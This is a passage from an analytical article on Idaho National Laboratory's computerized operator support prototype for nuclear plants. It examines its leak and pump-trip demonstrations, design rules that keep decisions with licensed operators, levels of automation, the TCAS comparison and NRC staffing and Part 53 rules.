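Under the existing procedure, operators must check whether a leak exceeds the plant's capacity to refill the volume control tank. If it does, they must trip the reactor by hand. The leak in the demonstration exceeds that capacity, so it would have ended in a shutdown under this procedure.

The rule is meant to protect the pumps of the chemical and volume control system, which a low tank level could damage. Thomas and colleagues explain that it also rests on the judgment that operators would have difficulty locating the leak, and deciding whether they could isolate it, in the time available. Software that located the leak within that time would weaken this part of the reasoning.

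According to the 2013 report, the support system only opens procedures the crew would use anyway, but in this case the existing procedure calls for a trip and the version on the screen leads to a bypass. The 2015 report contains a likely explanation. It mentions that a "tailored procedure" might be available for a fault, and gives the example of an extra step to move the diverter valve and bypass the demineralizer loop. If the bypass was added in this way, the plant avoids the trip partly because someone has changed the procedure. A utility would have to justify that change separately, and its case would depend on how far it could trust the diagnosis.

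### A pump stops and nobody knows why

In the second demonstration, the software fails to find a cause. Charging pump A stops. The charging pumps return coolant to the reactor circuit and supply water to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. Both flows drop to zero, and within seconds their tiles turn yellow and then red. A heat exchanger also begins to heat up because the charging flow no longer cools it.

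Early detection doesn't help here because the ordinary alarms come on almost at once. The recommender reports the stopped pump, highlights it on the diagram and starts looking for the cause. It then displays a message that it could not identify one. Charging pumps can stop because of an electrical or mechanical fault, but operating experience shows that they also sometimes trip for no good reason.

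Even so, the recommender proposes APP-ALB-06, the procedure for an unexplained trip of the pump's circuit breaker. Here the system falls back on operators' existing practice of choosing procedures by symptom rather than by cause. The crew still saves the time needed to find the right page, and has the controls for both pumps on the same screen.

Following the procedure, the operator first tries to restart pump A. It does not start, which suggests that the trip was not spurious, and a large red X appears over the pump on the diagram. The operator uses the button now active in the right-hand column to switch pump A off, so that it cannot try to start automatically before someone has repaired it, and then starts pump B. Once charging flow and pressure have returned, the recommender reports that the loss of charging is over. The cause is still unknown, but the recommender can now suggest that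 the crew alert maintenance and lock out pump A so that people can work on it safely.

How long does the operator have? With no charging flow, the level in the pressurizer falls by about 2 percentage points a minute toward a low-level alarm at 17 percent. If that rate holds, the time available is:

minutes available = (starting level − 17) ÷ 2

If the level starts at 60 percent, for example, and falls by 2 points a minute, it will reach the 17 percent alarm in (60 − 17) ÷ 2 = 21.5 minutes. If the operator needs 5 minutes to try pump A and start pump B, the level will drop to 50 percent, still well above the alarm. From a starting level of 40 percent, the operator would have only 11.5 minutes before the alarm. If the level fell from 60 percent by 2.5 points a minute, the operator would have about 17 minutes.

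In this demonstration the countdown runs to an alarm, while the general description of the countdown refers to a reactor trip or another safety action. Reaching an alarm would be much less serious, so the operator needs the note that names the event as well as the number of minutes.

### Three ways to carry out a step

Once the procedure is open, the operator can carry out its steps in three ways. The first is to work the switches on the control board, as crews do now. The second is to use the soft controls inside the on-screen procedure, pressing once for each step. The third is automatic execution, in which the operator presses a run button and the computer works through a sequence of steps. A line of text beside the button describes the steps in the sequence.

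In step 4 of the leak procedure, the operator can move the valves using soft controls or automatic execution. With soft controls, the operator presses a button to turn ICS-50, watches a progress indicator until the valve has moved, then presses another button to close ICS-98. With automatic execution, the operator presses one button and the computer performs both actions in order. The operator can also combine the two methods, such as by turning the first valve with its own button and letting the computer finish the sequence.

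The operator can stop the sequence at any time and resume it later. If a valve is partway through its travel when the sequence stops, it could stay where it is, finish moving or return to its original position. Thomas and colleagues do not give a general rule, but say that designers must carefully choose the appropriate behavior for each action. A half-open valve might be harmless in one pipe but cause a new problem in another.

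In 2011, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 1786, a guide to computer-based procedures for nuclear plants. Ulrich and colleagues summarize the guide in a 2017 report. They say it distinguishes three types of procedure, and they propose calling automatic execution a fourth. The table applies each type to the leaking demineralizer.

| Type of procedure | What the screen provides | How the operator would isolate the leak |
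|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The text of the procedure | Read the instruments and work the valve switches on the control board |
| Type 2 | The text, with live plant readings in the steps | Read the tank level on the screen, but work the valve switches on the board |
| Type 3 | Text, readings and soft controls | Press one on-screen button for each valve |
| "Type 4" (Idaho proposal) | All of these, plus automatic execution | Press the run button once, then watch both valves move and stop the sequence if necessary |

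The 2013 report has no fourth type and discusses soft controls and automatic sequences together under Type 3, citing the guide's advice on sequences of steps that a computer can execute. The later label for a fourth type is useful because it separates two rather different jobs for the operator. An operator who presses a button for every valve can reconsider before each action, while one who starts a sequence has to notice a problem and interrupt. It is debatable whether a single press amounts to a decision about every step.

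### What later versions connected

The prototype could exchange data with the plant simulator from the start, but connecting it to a diagnostic program took four years. In 2015 the designers added a second display with an overview of the whole plant, and wrote in that year's report that the link to PRODIAG "could and eventually will" exist. *Computerized Operator Support System*, a conference paper from the second phase of the project, lists a different diagnostic method among the prototype's functions: a mathematical model of the chemical and volume control system based on enthalpy, a measure of the heat the coolant carries.

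In June 2016 the designers moved the prototype to a simulation of a partner utility's plant, so that operators from that plant could try it in August. The new simulator came from a different supplier, and there was too little time to rebuild the connection to PRO-AID, PRODIAG's successor. The researchers therefore exported data from the simulator, ran the diagnosis beforehand, and built its results and their timing into the prototype. Unlike in 2013, the diagnoses on the screen came from an actual diagnostic program, but the program still did not run during the scenario.

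In August 2017, software called a bridge read the simulated plant's data as the scenario unfolded and passed them to PRO-AID, whose diagnoses then appeared on the operators' screens.

In one of the 2017 scenarios, which resembled the leaking demineralizer, a small leak began in the letdown line just after a heat exchanger. PRO-AID identified a fault within 18 seconds, while the plant's own alarms would not have come on until 26 minutes after the leak began. But the diagnosis was much vaguer than the scripted one of 2013. With the available instruments, PRO-AID could narrow the location only to the stretch of line between an isolation valve and the coolant filters, and could not determine whether the line had broken or become blocked.

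The recommender still directed the operators to the procedure for a loss of letdown, which apparently covered all the possibilities. They could use it to isolate the line and keep the plant running.

In the other new scenario, a seal failed on a reactor coolant pump. PRO-AID traced the fault to the seal within a few seconds, although the leak was too small to set off any plant alarm. The researchers stopped the scenario once the operators had confirmed the diagnosis, so it did not reach a remedy.

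PRO-AID's output is not in a form that operators can readily use. Ulrich and colleagues wrote that someone would have to develop a language for translating it, with terms taken from the plant's procedures. Otherwise operators would have to connect the diagnosis to the procedure themselves, which the recommender is supposed to do for them.

For the turbine control system, Ulrich and colleagues also tried a version that offers less advice. It shows the number of active faults, marks each affected component with a letter and describes the problem in a short message, but it does not open a procedure. The operators have to find the underlying cause and a way to recover, so the designers don't have to prepare a response to every fault. Instead of using PRO-AID, the researchers chose four scenarios in advance and relied on simple checks, such as whether a steam valve's position matched the flow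 through it.

In one respect, the turbine version does more on its own than the original. When it detects a faulty reading, it can, without being asked, replace the number on the display with an estimate and add a message about the change. This doesn't move any equipment, but it changes the information operators act on.

The final design also left out soft controls and automatic execution, because Ulrich and colleagues were concerned that regulators might not accept them. Crews in the project's simulator studies used Type 2 procedures, which have live readings but neither of those features. The studies therefore provide no evidence about how crews would use automatic execution, or how quickly they would stop a sequence that was going wrong.

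## Which design rules keep the decision with the operator?

A support system "cannot encroach on the duties and responsibilities of a licensed operator", Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2013. They listed five rules that must hold at all times:

- The system takes no control actions on the plant.
- Recommended actions happen only when an operator commands them, either by hand or through an approved computer-based procedure system.
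- Operators can inspect and understand the logic behind the advice.
- Operators can disregard the system or turn it off, and deal with the fault in the traditional way.
- Operators can take manual control of an automated sequence at any time, and restart it at any time.

The ban on control actions depends on how the software's components are connected. In the prototype, the recommender can display messages, highlight equipment and open procedures, but it cannot move a valve. But the prototype as a whole has a two-way link to the simulated plant, because its on-screen buttons have to send commands as well as receive readings. A programmer could therefore break the rule with a small change, such as making a procedure start automatically when the countdown reaches zero. Putting the diagnostic program on a separate, read-only connection would make that harder.

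To implement the rule about commands, the prototype has a button for each action and a run button for automatic execution. The rule assumes that every button press is intentional. Ulrich and colleagues report that the six licensed operators who tried the prototype in 2016 worried about pressing a soft control by mistake and about touchscreens registering touches that nobody had made. An accidental press would look like an operator's command in the computer's log, even though nobody had decided to give one. The operators suggested a confirmation box for certain actions, but if there were too many, people would start to press them out of habit and again give commands without a decision.

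The freedom to turn the system off is the least well implemented of the five. The prototype has a "Disregard" button, which silences a warning for five minutes in the stopped-pump demonstration. But the specification at the back of Thomas and colleagues' 2013 report requires the recommender to "always be active". Perhaps they meant that it should keep running in the background while operators ignore it, but operators still wouldn't be able to turn it off.

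Operators also need another way to work when they reject the system's advice or turn it off. After pressing "Disregard", they were supposed to pick another procedure from an on-screen list, but the specification left the button for that list disabled in the first prototype. By 2016, the displays had replaced many of the old gauges and switches, so a crew that turned everything off would also have lost much of its ordinary view of the system. The designers kept mainly the safety-related instruments and controls in physical form. Operators who tried this layout wanted to keep physical switches for critical, urgent actions such as shutting down the reactor.

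Manual takeover relies on the stop and abort buttons. It would fail if a sequence finished before anyone could react, or if the operator could not tell how far it had got. Restarting is also risky, because the plant may have changed since the sequence stopped. Someone may have moved a valve by hand, for example, so the software should recheck the valve positions and the procedure's conditions before continuing to the next step.

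### What counts as transparent

The rule about logic is the hardest to define. Thomas and colleagues require the logic to be "assessable and transparent". In *Staying Ahead of the Curve*, an article for the US Department of Energy, Menser quotes Richard Vilim of Argonne as saying that the diagnostic software is "not some black box" and reasons "just like an operator would reason".

An operator could understand the program's method, including how a leak upsets the balance of water in a pipe, and still not know why the program has attributed a fault to one particular pump seal. To check that diagnosis, the operator would need to see which readings the program used, which it rejected as faulty and which other explanations it ruled out.

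Some of the evidence may be calculated rather than measured. Menser reports that PRO-AID's calculated values almost double the number of plant variables available. That should make diagnoses more precise. But operators have no gauge to check a calculated flow against, so the screen would have to show the readings used to calculate it.

During the letdown line leak in the 2017 simulator study, the display highlighted the equipment that might be at fault. The operators thought this could draw attention to the wrong information and wanted the display to direct them to the reduced letdown flow instead. They could then judge the evidence for themselves rather than being shown the program's conclusion about which pipe was at fault. Ulrich and colleagues agreed, but said they would need further analysis to work out how software could choose the most relevant reading for each fault.

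The failed pump seal in the same study went better. After PRO-AID's warning, the operators looked at the pressures around the pump and reached the same diagnosis in under two minutes. They had readings to check, knew what those readings meant and were in no hurry. If any of these conditions is missing, operators may not check the system's logic even when it is open to inspection.

### Levels of automation

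Engineers use a standard ten-level scale to describe how much a computer does and how much it leaves to people. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases the version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, and applies each level to the leaking demineralizer, where the remedy is to move two valves.

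| Level | What the computer does | Applied to the leaking demineralizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Operators find and isolate the leak themselves |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every procedure that could apply |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the two or three best candidates |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends the leakage procedure |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Moves both valves after the operator presses a button |
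| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Announces that it will move the valves in 60 seconds unless someone cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | Moves the valves and displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if they ask | Moves the valves and records it in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if it decides to | Moves the valves and reports only what its program treats as important |
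| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Moves the valves with no report and no means of stopping it |

Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that the scale mainly concerns choosing and carrying out actions, whereas computers also collect and interpret information. They separated four kinds of work: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. One number is rarely enough to describe a whole system, because a machine can do nearly all of one kind of work and none of another. They proposed that designers choose a level for each, starting with its likely effects on people, such as their workload, situation awareness and skills. Designers would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

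The NRC uses a shorter scale in NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces. The 2020 revision has five levels: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. Under operation by consent, the automation acts when an operator directs or approves it. Under operation by exception, it runs on its own except in particular situations that require an operator's approval. The plant protection system is close to the autonomous end because it shuts down the reactor without operator approval.

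### Approval or veto

The important boundary for a support system is between levels 5 and 6. At both levels the computer chooses the action and the operator can prevent it, but if the operator does nothing, the computer carries out the action only at level 6.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The crew responds to nine in ten and is too busy to respond to the rest. Among those it responds to, it accepts all the correct ones and spots 80 percent of the wrong ones.

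If the system needs approval to act, it carries out 855 of the 950 correct actions, and the other 95 do not happen because nobody responds. The crew reviews 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations, catches 36 and approves 9. If the system acts unless someone vetoes it, all 950 correct actions go ahead, along with 14 wrong ones: the same 9 plus the 5 that nobody reviewed. In this example, switching from approval to veto adds 95 correct actions and 5 wrong ones.

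Because nuclear plants have automatic protection, designers have good reason to make doing nothing the default when operators don't answer a recommendation. The fault usually develops until the operators act or the protection system trips the reactor, which is expensive but safe. A wrong action could cause a real problem in a plant that was running normally apart from a bad sensor.

How much the operator contributes depends on the crew's alertness as well as the default. Suppose the crew still has to approve every action but has come to rely on the system, and now catches only 40 percent of the wrong recommendations it looks at. It would approve 27 wrong actions instead of 9, nearly twice the 14 that got through under veto with an alert crew.

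### Where the prototype fits

The Idaho prototype has a different level for each kind of work:

| Function | Kind of work | Who starts it | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating whether sensors are reading correctly | Acquiring information | The software | 7 |
| Replacing a bad reading on the turbine display | Acquiring information | The software, which then displays a message | 7 |
| Diagnosing a fault | Analyzing information | The software | 7 |
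| Listing several procedures in order of priority | Selecting a decision | The software, but an operator chooses | 3 |
| Recommending one procedure | Selecting a decision | The software, but an operator accepts or declines | 4 |
| Moving one valve with a soft control | Implementing an action | An operator, for each valve | 4 |
| Automatic execution | Implementing an action | An operator, once for the whole sequence | 5 |

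The levels for sensors and diagnosis are loose analogies, since the scale was not really made for them. Still, the software handles information on its own and waits for a person before it operates the controls. Such a system can follow all five of the 2013 rules and still give the operator readings that the software has corrected, a cause it has identified and a procedure it has picked.

The replacement readings on Ulrich and colleagues' turbine display change only what the screen shows, so they do not break the ban on the support system controlling the plant. But nobody approves them beforehand, and an operator who missed the message could mistake an estimate for a measurement.

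In one of the turbine scenarios, the software also checked the crew, raising a warning when an operator took an action that did not correspond to a procedure. This could catch a slip, but it could also discourage an operator who had good reason to depart from the expected path, even though the software could not stop anyone.

### How far "advisory only" holds

In *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), Boring, Thomas and colleagues describe these systems as advisory systems, not automated control systems, and write that they can help operators "without taking away operator control".

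The 2013 report is less consistent. In its table of functions, the support system can run parts of a procedure "as a script", and the normal manner of working is available only "time permitting". That condition is troubling because it suggests that the script is for when the operator is short of time, which is also when checking it would be hardest.

A flowchart on the next page goes further. The system diagnoses the fault and tells the operator its type and location. It then matches the fault to a script, which is "then executed". The operator monitors the plant's response and takes manual control "if not satisfied". The chart has no step at which the operator approves the script. Taken literally, it shows a system at level 6 or 7, in which the operator's job is to interrupt.

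The five rules are directly below the flowchart, and the detailed design is consistent with them, since automatic execution starts only when someone presses run. The most reasonable reading is therefore that the table and the chart leave out a step that was taken for granted. But a company that worked from the flowchart alone would build a system that the rules forbid.

Ulrich and colleagues propose the label "Type 4" for automated procedures, but their chapter on the first operator study calls them "Type 3". The operators did not want the procedure system to take automatic actions without their permission. Ulrich and colleagues add that the operators did want more automation once they were familiar with it, provided that it proved reliable enough.

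The diagnostic software could also be used for more than advice. Menser describes PRO-AID as a candidate building block for the long-term goal of running a nuclear plant almost autonomously. The Idaho prototype is still advisory, but its limits therefore come from the rules and connections around the diagnostic program rather than from the program itself.

### When approval becomes a formality

An operator can have the final say and still have little basis for a decision. Several features of the Idaho design make this more likely, even where they save time.

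Ulrich and colleagues expect shorter procedures, in which the diagnostic steps only verify the cause that the software has identified. A crew that checks only whether the demineralizer is at fault, rather than asking what is wrong with the plant, may never look at the reading that points to a different cause.

Computer-based procedures can also gather steps from several procedures into one list, so operators spend less time turning pages and keeping their place. But Ulrich and colleagues warn that the combined list removes context that the printed layout provided, such as which procedure a step came from and what it was for. They note that even the most sophisticated system can be wrong, and that operators may then have to work out what to do themselves. For that they need to understand the reasons for the steps, so the designers wanted to preserve the structure of the original procedures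 in some form.

The operator's independent check that the right procedure is open has a similar weakness. The entry conditions on the procedure's first page come from the diagnosis displayed beside them, so an operator who only compares the two will find that they agree. Pressing the button for step 1 then automatically ticks the boxes for the conditions. The record would show that someone had acknowledged the conditions, but not whether anyone had looked at the plant.

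Even so, a good computer diagnosis could leave operators with more room for judgment than they have now. Operators already follow procedures and rely on alarms that other people designed. Checking a proposed cause can be easier than finding one, and a crew with ten spare minutes may think more clearly than one that has spent them searching through readings.

Whether this keeps the decision with the operators depends on how they use the time. Before acting, the crew would have to look at evidence that does not just repeat the diagnosis, as the operators did with the pump seal. They would also need a workable alternative if they disagreed, and a "Disregard" button that leads to a disabled list is a poor one. If checking takes longer than the time left on the countdown, or if management treats every refusal as an error, pressing the button is a formality even if the rules allow the crew to refuse.

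The turbine version leaves more of the judgment to the operator because it stops before recommending a procedure. Ulrich and colleagues chose this partly to let the operator "ultimately make the determination" about whether the warning was valid. The crew therefore does more of the work and gets less of the help that a support system is meant to provide.

### The comparison with aircraft

Thomas and colleagues' favorite precedent is the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its instruction to climb or descend is called a resolution advisory. They write that the pilot can choose not to follow it, and they call TCAS "a real success story" of an advisory system that complements a human operator.

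The statement is misleading as a description of the rules, although the pilot can physically refuse. The European Union's rules of the air require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if an air traffic controller has instructed otherwise. US regulations let pilots depart from a controller's clearance to follow one. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a page for professional pilots, notes that American practice already put the advisory ahead of the controller, and that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air transport, now agrees.

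On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after only one crew followed the advice of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. The aircraft were approaching each other at right angles and at the same height. TCAS told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but a Swiss air traffic controller had told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew followed the controller's instruction.

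Both aircraft descended, because the Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the controller repeated the instruction and told the Tupolev's crew to hurry, and they acknowledged it without mentioning that TCAS had told them to climb. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told them to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died, 60 of them passengers on the Tupolev, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

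The Tupolev's pilots were not solely to blame for not following the machine's advisory, because they had two sources of instructions and no unambiguous international rule about which came first. The German investigators found that ICAO's rules on how pilots should respond to these advisories were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The investigators also criticized the Swiss air traffic control company for its controller training and safety management.

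Obeying a TCAS advisory is nearly compulsory, partly because the units on the two aircraft communicate and choose complementary maneuvers, one up and one down. A pilot who does the opposite spoils the other pilot's escape as well. Pilots also have hardly any time to investigate. An advisory that the pilot flies by hand is at level 4 on the ten-level scale, the same as the Idaho recommender proposing a procedure, but the pilot has far less freedom to refuse. The scale shows who works the controls, while the freedom to refuse also depends on the rules people work under.

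Operators dealing with a leaking pipe in a nuclear plant do not need to obey advice the way pilots are told to obey TCAS. No second crew is relying on them to make a matching move, and PRO-AID found the leak in the 2017 simulation long before any alarm was due, so they can check the advice before acting. TCAS offers little support for the claim that operators keep their independence when a machine advises them, because aviation has largely told pilots not to exercise that independence.

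TCAS is better evidence that professionals will accept advice from a machine with a good record. Thomas and colleagues attribute its acceptance to proven reliability, clear presentation and a long effort to reduce unnecessary alerts. The Idaho prototype has no such operating record.

Überlingen also shows a gap in the five rules. They refer to "the operator", but a control room has a supervisor and several reactor operators. One of them might want to follow the system's advice while another disagrees, or the supervisor might give an order that contradicts it. A plant that installs a support system would need to state that the supervisor still directs the crew when the system recommends something else, and to train crews to report the conflict aloud.

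## Why advise the operator instead of automating the response?

Nuclear plants already automate the fastest jobs, such as tripping the reactor, and the most routine ones, such as keeping a tank level steady. The dispute is about upsets that develop over minutes, such as a leaking demineralizer or a stopped charging pump. In these cases, either a person or a computer could act on a good diagnosis and avoid an unnecessary trip.

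Idaho National Laboratory first argued for automating operators' actions during upsets. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, which it published in September 2012, described the benefits of doing so and identified situations where automation would be an advantage. According to Thomas and colleagues, the paper noted that operators sometimes cannot diagnose a fault and act on it in time.

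Fourteen months later, Thomas and colleagues started from the same problem and proposed advice instead. They pointed to other industries, where advisory systems had improved operators' performance and left them in charge. This suggests that advice can work, but it doesn't show that automation would work less well. They also recommended the support system for "fast-moving, complex events", in which operators have the least time to check its advice. The case for advising operators rather than automating the response therefore needs other arguments.

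### Faults that nobody planned for

An automatic response needs a rule for when to start, and in the Idaho design someone has to write the response to each fault in advance. A crew can also deal with faults that have no prewritten response, by combining procedures, calling an engineer or sending someone to look at a pipe.

US regulations allow for such cases. Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations lets a company depart from its license conditions in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect the public, with no obvious alternative within the license that would protect people equally well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. It is hard to see how a designer could write this provision into a controller, since its purpose is to allow actions that the existing rules do not.

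But people can also improvise badly. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency water injection that the core needed. An automatic system that the operators could not override would have done better in those first few minutes.

Most upsets are also fairly ordinary. A plant could automate the response to familiar faults and leave unfamiliar ones to the crew, if the software could reliably tell them apart. That is difficult because an unfamiliar fault can affect the instruments in the same way as a familiar one. In the feedwater study by Nguyen and colleagues, two deteriorating heaters produced the same symptoms as one bad flow meter. A controller that recognized only the bad meter would have responded to the wrong problem, with no indication that anything was unusual.

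An operator is most useful here when they have information the software lacks. They might remember that a maintenance team was working on that line in the morning, or hear from someone in the building that the floor is dry. An operator who has only the software's readings is much less likely to notice that it has misidentified a new fault as an old one.

### How much testing would be enough?

Controllers that learn from data are hard to verify because engineers cannot read their behavior as a list of rules, and further learning changes the controller after it has been tested. This is a good reason not to let such a controller operate valves, but it does not apply to the Idaho prototype, whose responses come from a fixed table and written procedures. Engineers could test a two-valve sequence under every plant condition they thought relevant.

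Verifying the diagnosis that would start the sequence is harder. Suppose a diagnostic program makes no mistakes in n independent tests, and the tests are representative of the faults it will meet in service. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives a simple rule:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with 95 percent confidence that a diagnostic program is wrong on fewer than one in 1,000 faults, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake. Argonne's blind test of PRODIAG used 39 cases, and the program missed two. A simulator can run thousands of cases, but only with the kinds of fault its programmers knew how to model.

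Requiring an operator's approval reduces the amount of testing needed. If operators catch four out of five wrong diagnoses, a program that is wrong once in 200 faults will lead to a wrong action only once in 1,000. Engineers could demonstrate that with about 600 error-free tests instead of 3,000. They would also have to demonstrate that operators catch four out of five wrong diagnoses, which takes experiments with real crews, under realistic workloads and with advice that is sometimes wrong. Without those experiments, a developer has not verified the combined system and is only assuming that the operators will make up for the software's errors.

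### Two chances to notice a mistake

A common argument for advising the operator is that a person and a machine can catch each other's errors. This works well when they make different errors, but the operators and the diagnostic program read many of the same instruments, so a bad sensor can mislead both.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes 50 wrong diagnoses, 30 because of flaws in its reasoning and 20 because of misleading readings. The crew catches 80 percent of the reasoning mistakes but only 10 percent of those caused by the readings, because it sees the same misleading readings on the control board. It would miss 6 reasoning mistakes and 18 caused by the readings, or 24 in total. A designer who assumed that the crew would catch 80 percent of all mistakes would have expected it to miss only 10.

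In this example, adding an independent instrument might help more than adding another person. The sump level is new evidence that both the crew and the software can use to tell a leaking pipe from a bad flow meter.

Machines also check operators, sometimes by blocking an action instead of advising against it. Ulrich and colleagues describe electrical and mechanical lockouts on traditional control boards, which can prevent an operator from, for instance, turning on a pump that removes fluid while another pump is injecting it. The operator can't dismiss the lockout by pressing a "Disregard" button. Plants have accepted this because the forbidden combination is easy to define and there is rarely a good reason to want it.

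A person and a machine can check each other in several ways. The machine can propose an action for a person to approve, as in the Idaho design, or a person can act within limits that the machine enforces. The machine could also act while a person watches, but people who mostly watch tend to lose practice and come to rely on the automation.

### What the law requires of a person

Under US law, with limited exceptions, a company operating a nuclear power reactor may not let anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls. Section 50.54 makes this a condition of every operating license for today's power reactors.

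The eCFR defines "controls" narrowly, as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows, holds steady or dies away. Under a looser rule, people may operate other equipment that may affect power or reactivity, but only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator present at the controls.

The chemical and volume control system maintains the amount of coolant and adjusts the concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. Some of its valves can therefore affect reactivity, even if they mainly control the flow of water. An operator who presses the run button for automatic execution has plainly consented. If the software announced that it would move the valves in 60 seconds and nobody objected, it would be much harder to argue that the operator had consented.

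Neither rule mentions software, and both were evidently written with people in mind. Plants subject to these rules have a protection system that shuts down the reactor without any action by a licensed person, so § 50.54 does not rule out all automatic responses. A company that wanted to add one would presumably have to persuade the NRC that it belonged to the plant's approved design, as the protection system does.

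The staffing rules require a plant with one reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift while the reactor is running. A site with three running reactors in three separate control rooms needs four senior operators and six operators. At every running reactor, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls.

Keeping someone in one position around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people at 40 hours each. The four positions at a single reactor therefore require about 17 people before allowing for vacations, illness and training, even if the plant installs better software.

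West Germany's 30-minute rule required plants to protect themselves automatically for the first 30 minutes of an accident, without relying on their operators. This gave operators time to think, without which their qualifications would be of little use. Since the rule was about safety, it left open whether a computer should also intervene to keep the plant producing power.

Defenders of advice can argue that a licensed person remains responsible for the decision. This helps when someone has to judge that the license conditions no longer fit the emergency, because a named person must make that judgment before the action rather than explain it afterwards. The argument is less persuasive for routine faults. The conditions in § 50.54 bind the company that holds the plant's license, so someone would still be responsible for an automatic action. Asking for an operator's approval could even be less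 fair, if the operator then takes the blame for a diagnosis they had no realistic way to check.

### Why existing plants prefer advice

Convenience may do more than the other arguments to explain why these systems advise the operator. An operating plant already has procedures, training and a license built around its operators. A support system that opens a procedure leaves most of this in place, while one that moves valves would need a new safety case for the automatic action.

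Staffing rules also limit how much an existing plant would save through automation. The company would still need four licensed people on each shift, so the software would have to pay for itself by preventing shutdowns. Advice could prevent many of the same shutdowns, since the staff already on shift can carry it out.

In *Development of an Assessment Methodology*, Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues (2021) write that the industry is reluctant to modernize because its culture is risk-averse and it lacks a clear picture of what a modernized plant would be like. Companies doubt that digital technology will repay its cost, worry about licensing and cybersecurity, and have too little guidance on how to modify their power generation systems.

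Kovesdi and colleagues treat these as barriers to overcome and do not argue that automation is unsafe. They think the business case is improving because many American plants will seek to operate for more than 60 years, which gives them longer to recover an investment. If they are right, part of the industry's preference for advice reflects the age of its plants and the difficulty of changing them. A company designing a new reactor has no old control room to preserve and can decide from the start which jobs need a person.

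### Small reactors and the cost of a crew

For a very small reactor, staffing is a much bigger part of the decision. Congress defines a microreactor as an advanced reactor that produces no more than 50 megawatts of electricity. With four licensed people on shift, a 1,000-megawatt plant has 250 megawatts of capacity per person, a 50-megawatt reactor has 12.5, and a 5-megawatt reactor at a remote mine would have 1.25.

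One way to spread the cost is to move the operators away from the plant. Ulrich and colleagues trace remote control of machinery back to steamships. At first the captain used a telegraph to tell the engineers below deck to change speed. Remote gauges and switches later gave the bridge direct control of the engine, so fewer people had to relay readings and orders. A nuclear control room is already a few corridors away from the pumps it controls. Remote operation would increase that distance to perhaps hundreds of miles and rely on a communications link that might fail.

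The NRC has been changing its rules to accommodate reactors like these. On March 25, 2026, it affirmed the final version of Part 53, an optional alternative to the older licensing routes, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Part 53 distinguishes plants that depend on people to control the effects of an accident from "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which do not. Self-reliant plants can be staffed by generally licensed reactor operators, who work under a general license rather than individual ones and qualify through a training and examination program that the NRC has approved for the plant.

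The table compares the rules for today's plants with two sections of Part 53 in the eCFR: *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) and *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026).

| Question | Today's plants (§ 50.54) | Plants licensed under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may work the controls? | An operator or senior operator | One of these or, at a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed reactor operator |
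| When may people work other equipment that could affect reactor power? | With the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls | While a licensed person is monitoring the plant |
| How many people must be on shift? | A minimum set by a table in the regulations | A number that the company proposes and the NRC approves |
| How do operators keep the ability to shut down the reactor? | A licensed person is always at the controls | The design lets operators start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are |
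| Who approves an emergency departure from the license? | A senior operator | A senior operator or, at a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed reactor operator |

The change from consent to monitoring may matter because a person who has to consent can prevent an action by doing nothing, while a person who only monitors has to notice a problem and intervene. Under Part 53, the company must explain how it has divided the safety functions among people, automation and the reactor's physical characteristics, so the NRC can examine that choice for each design.

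Part 53 goes further for load following, in which a plant adjusts its output to match demand on the electricity grid. A person, an automated control system or a protection system with especially cautious setpoints must be able to refuse any demand that would threaten safe operation. The Idaho designers reserved the role of refusing a request for the operator alone.

Even a self-reliant plant needs enough people to monitor its reactors continuously, and they must be able to send staff to the equipment promptly. The plan for every Part 53 plant has to describe how engineers will help the crew with "a situation not covered by procedures or training". The older argument about unforeseen faults still applies to these plants, although the person who deals with the fault may be far from the reactor.

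### Part 57 and the reactor that can be left alone

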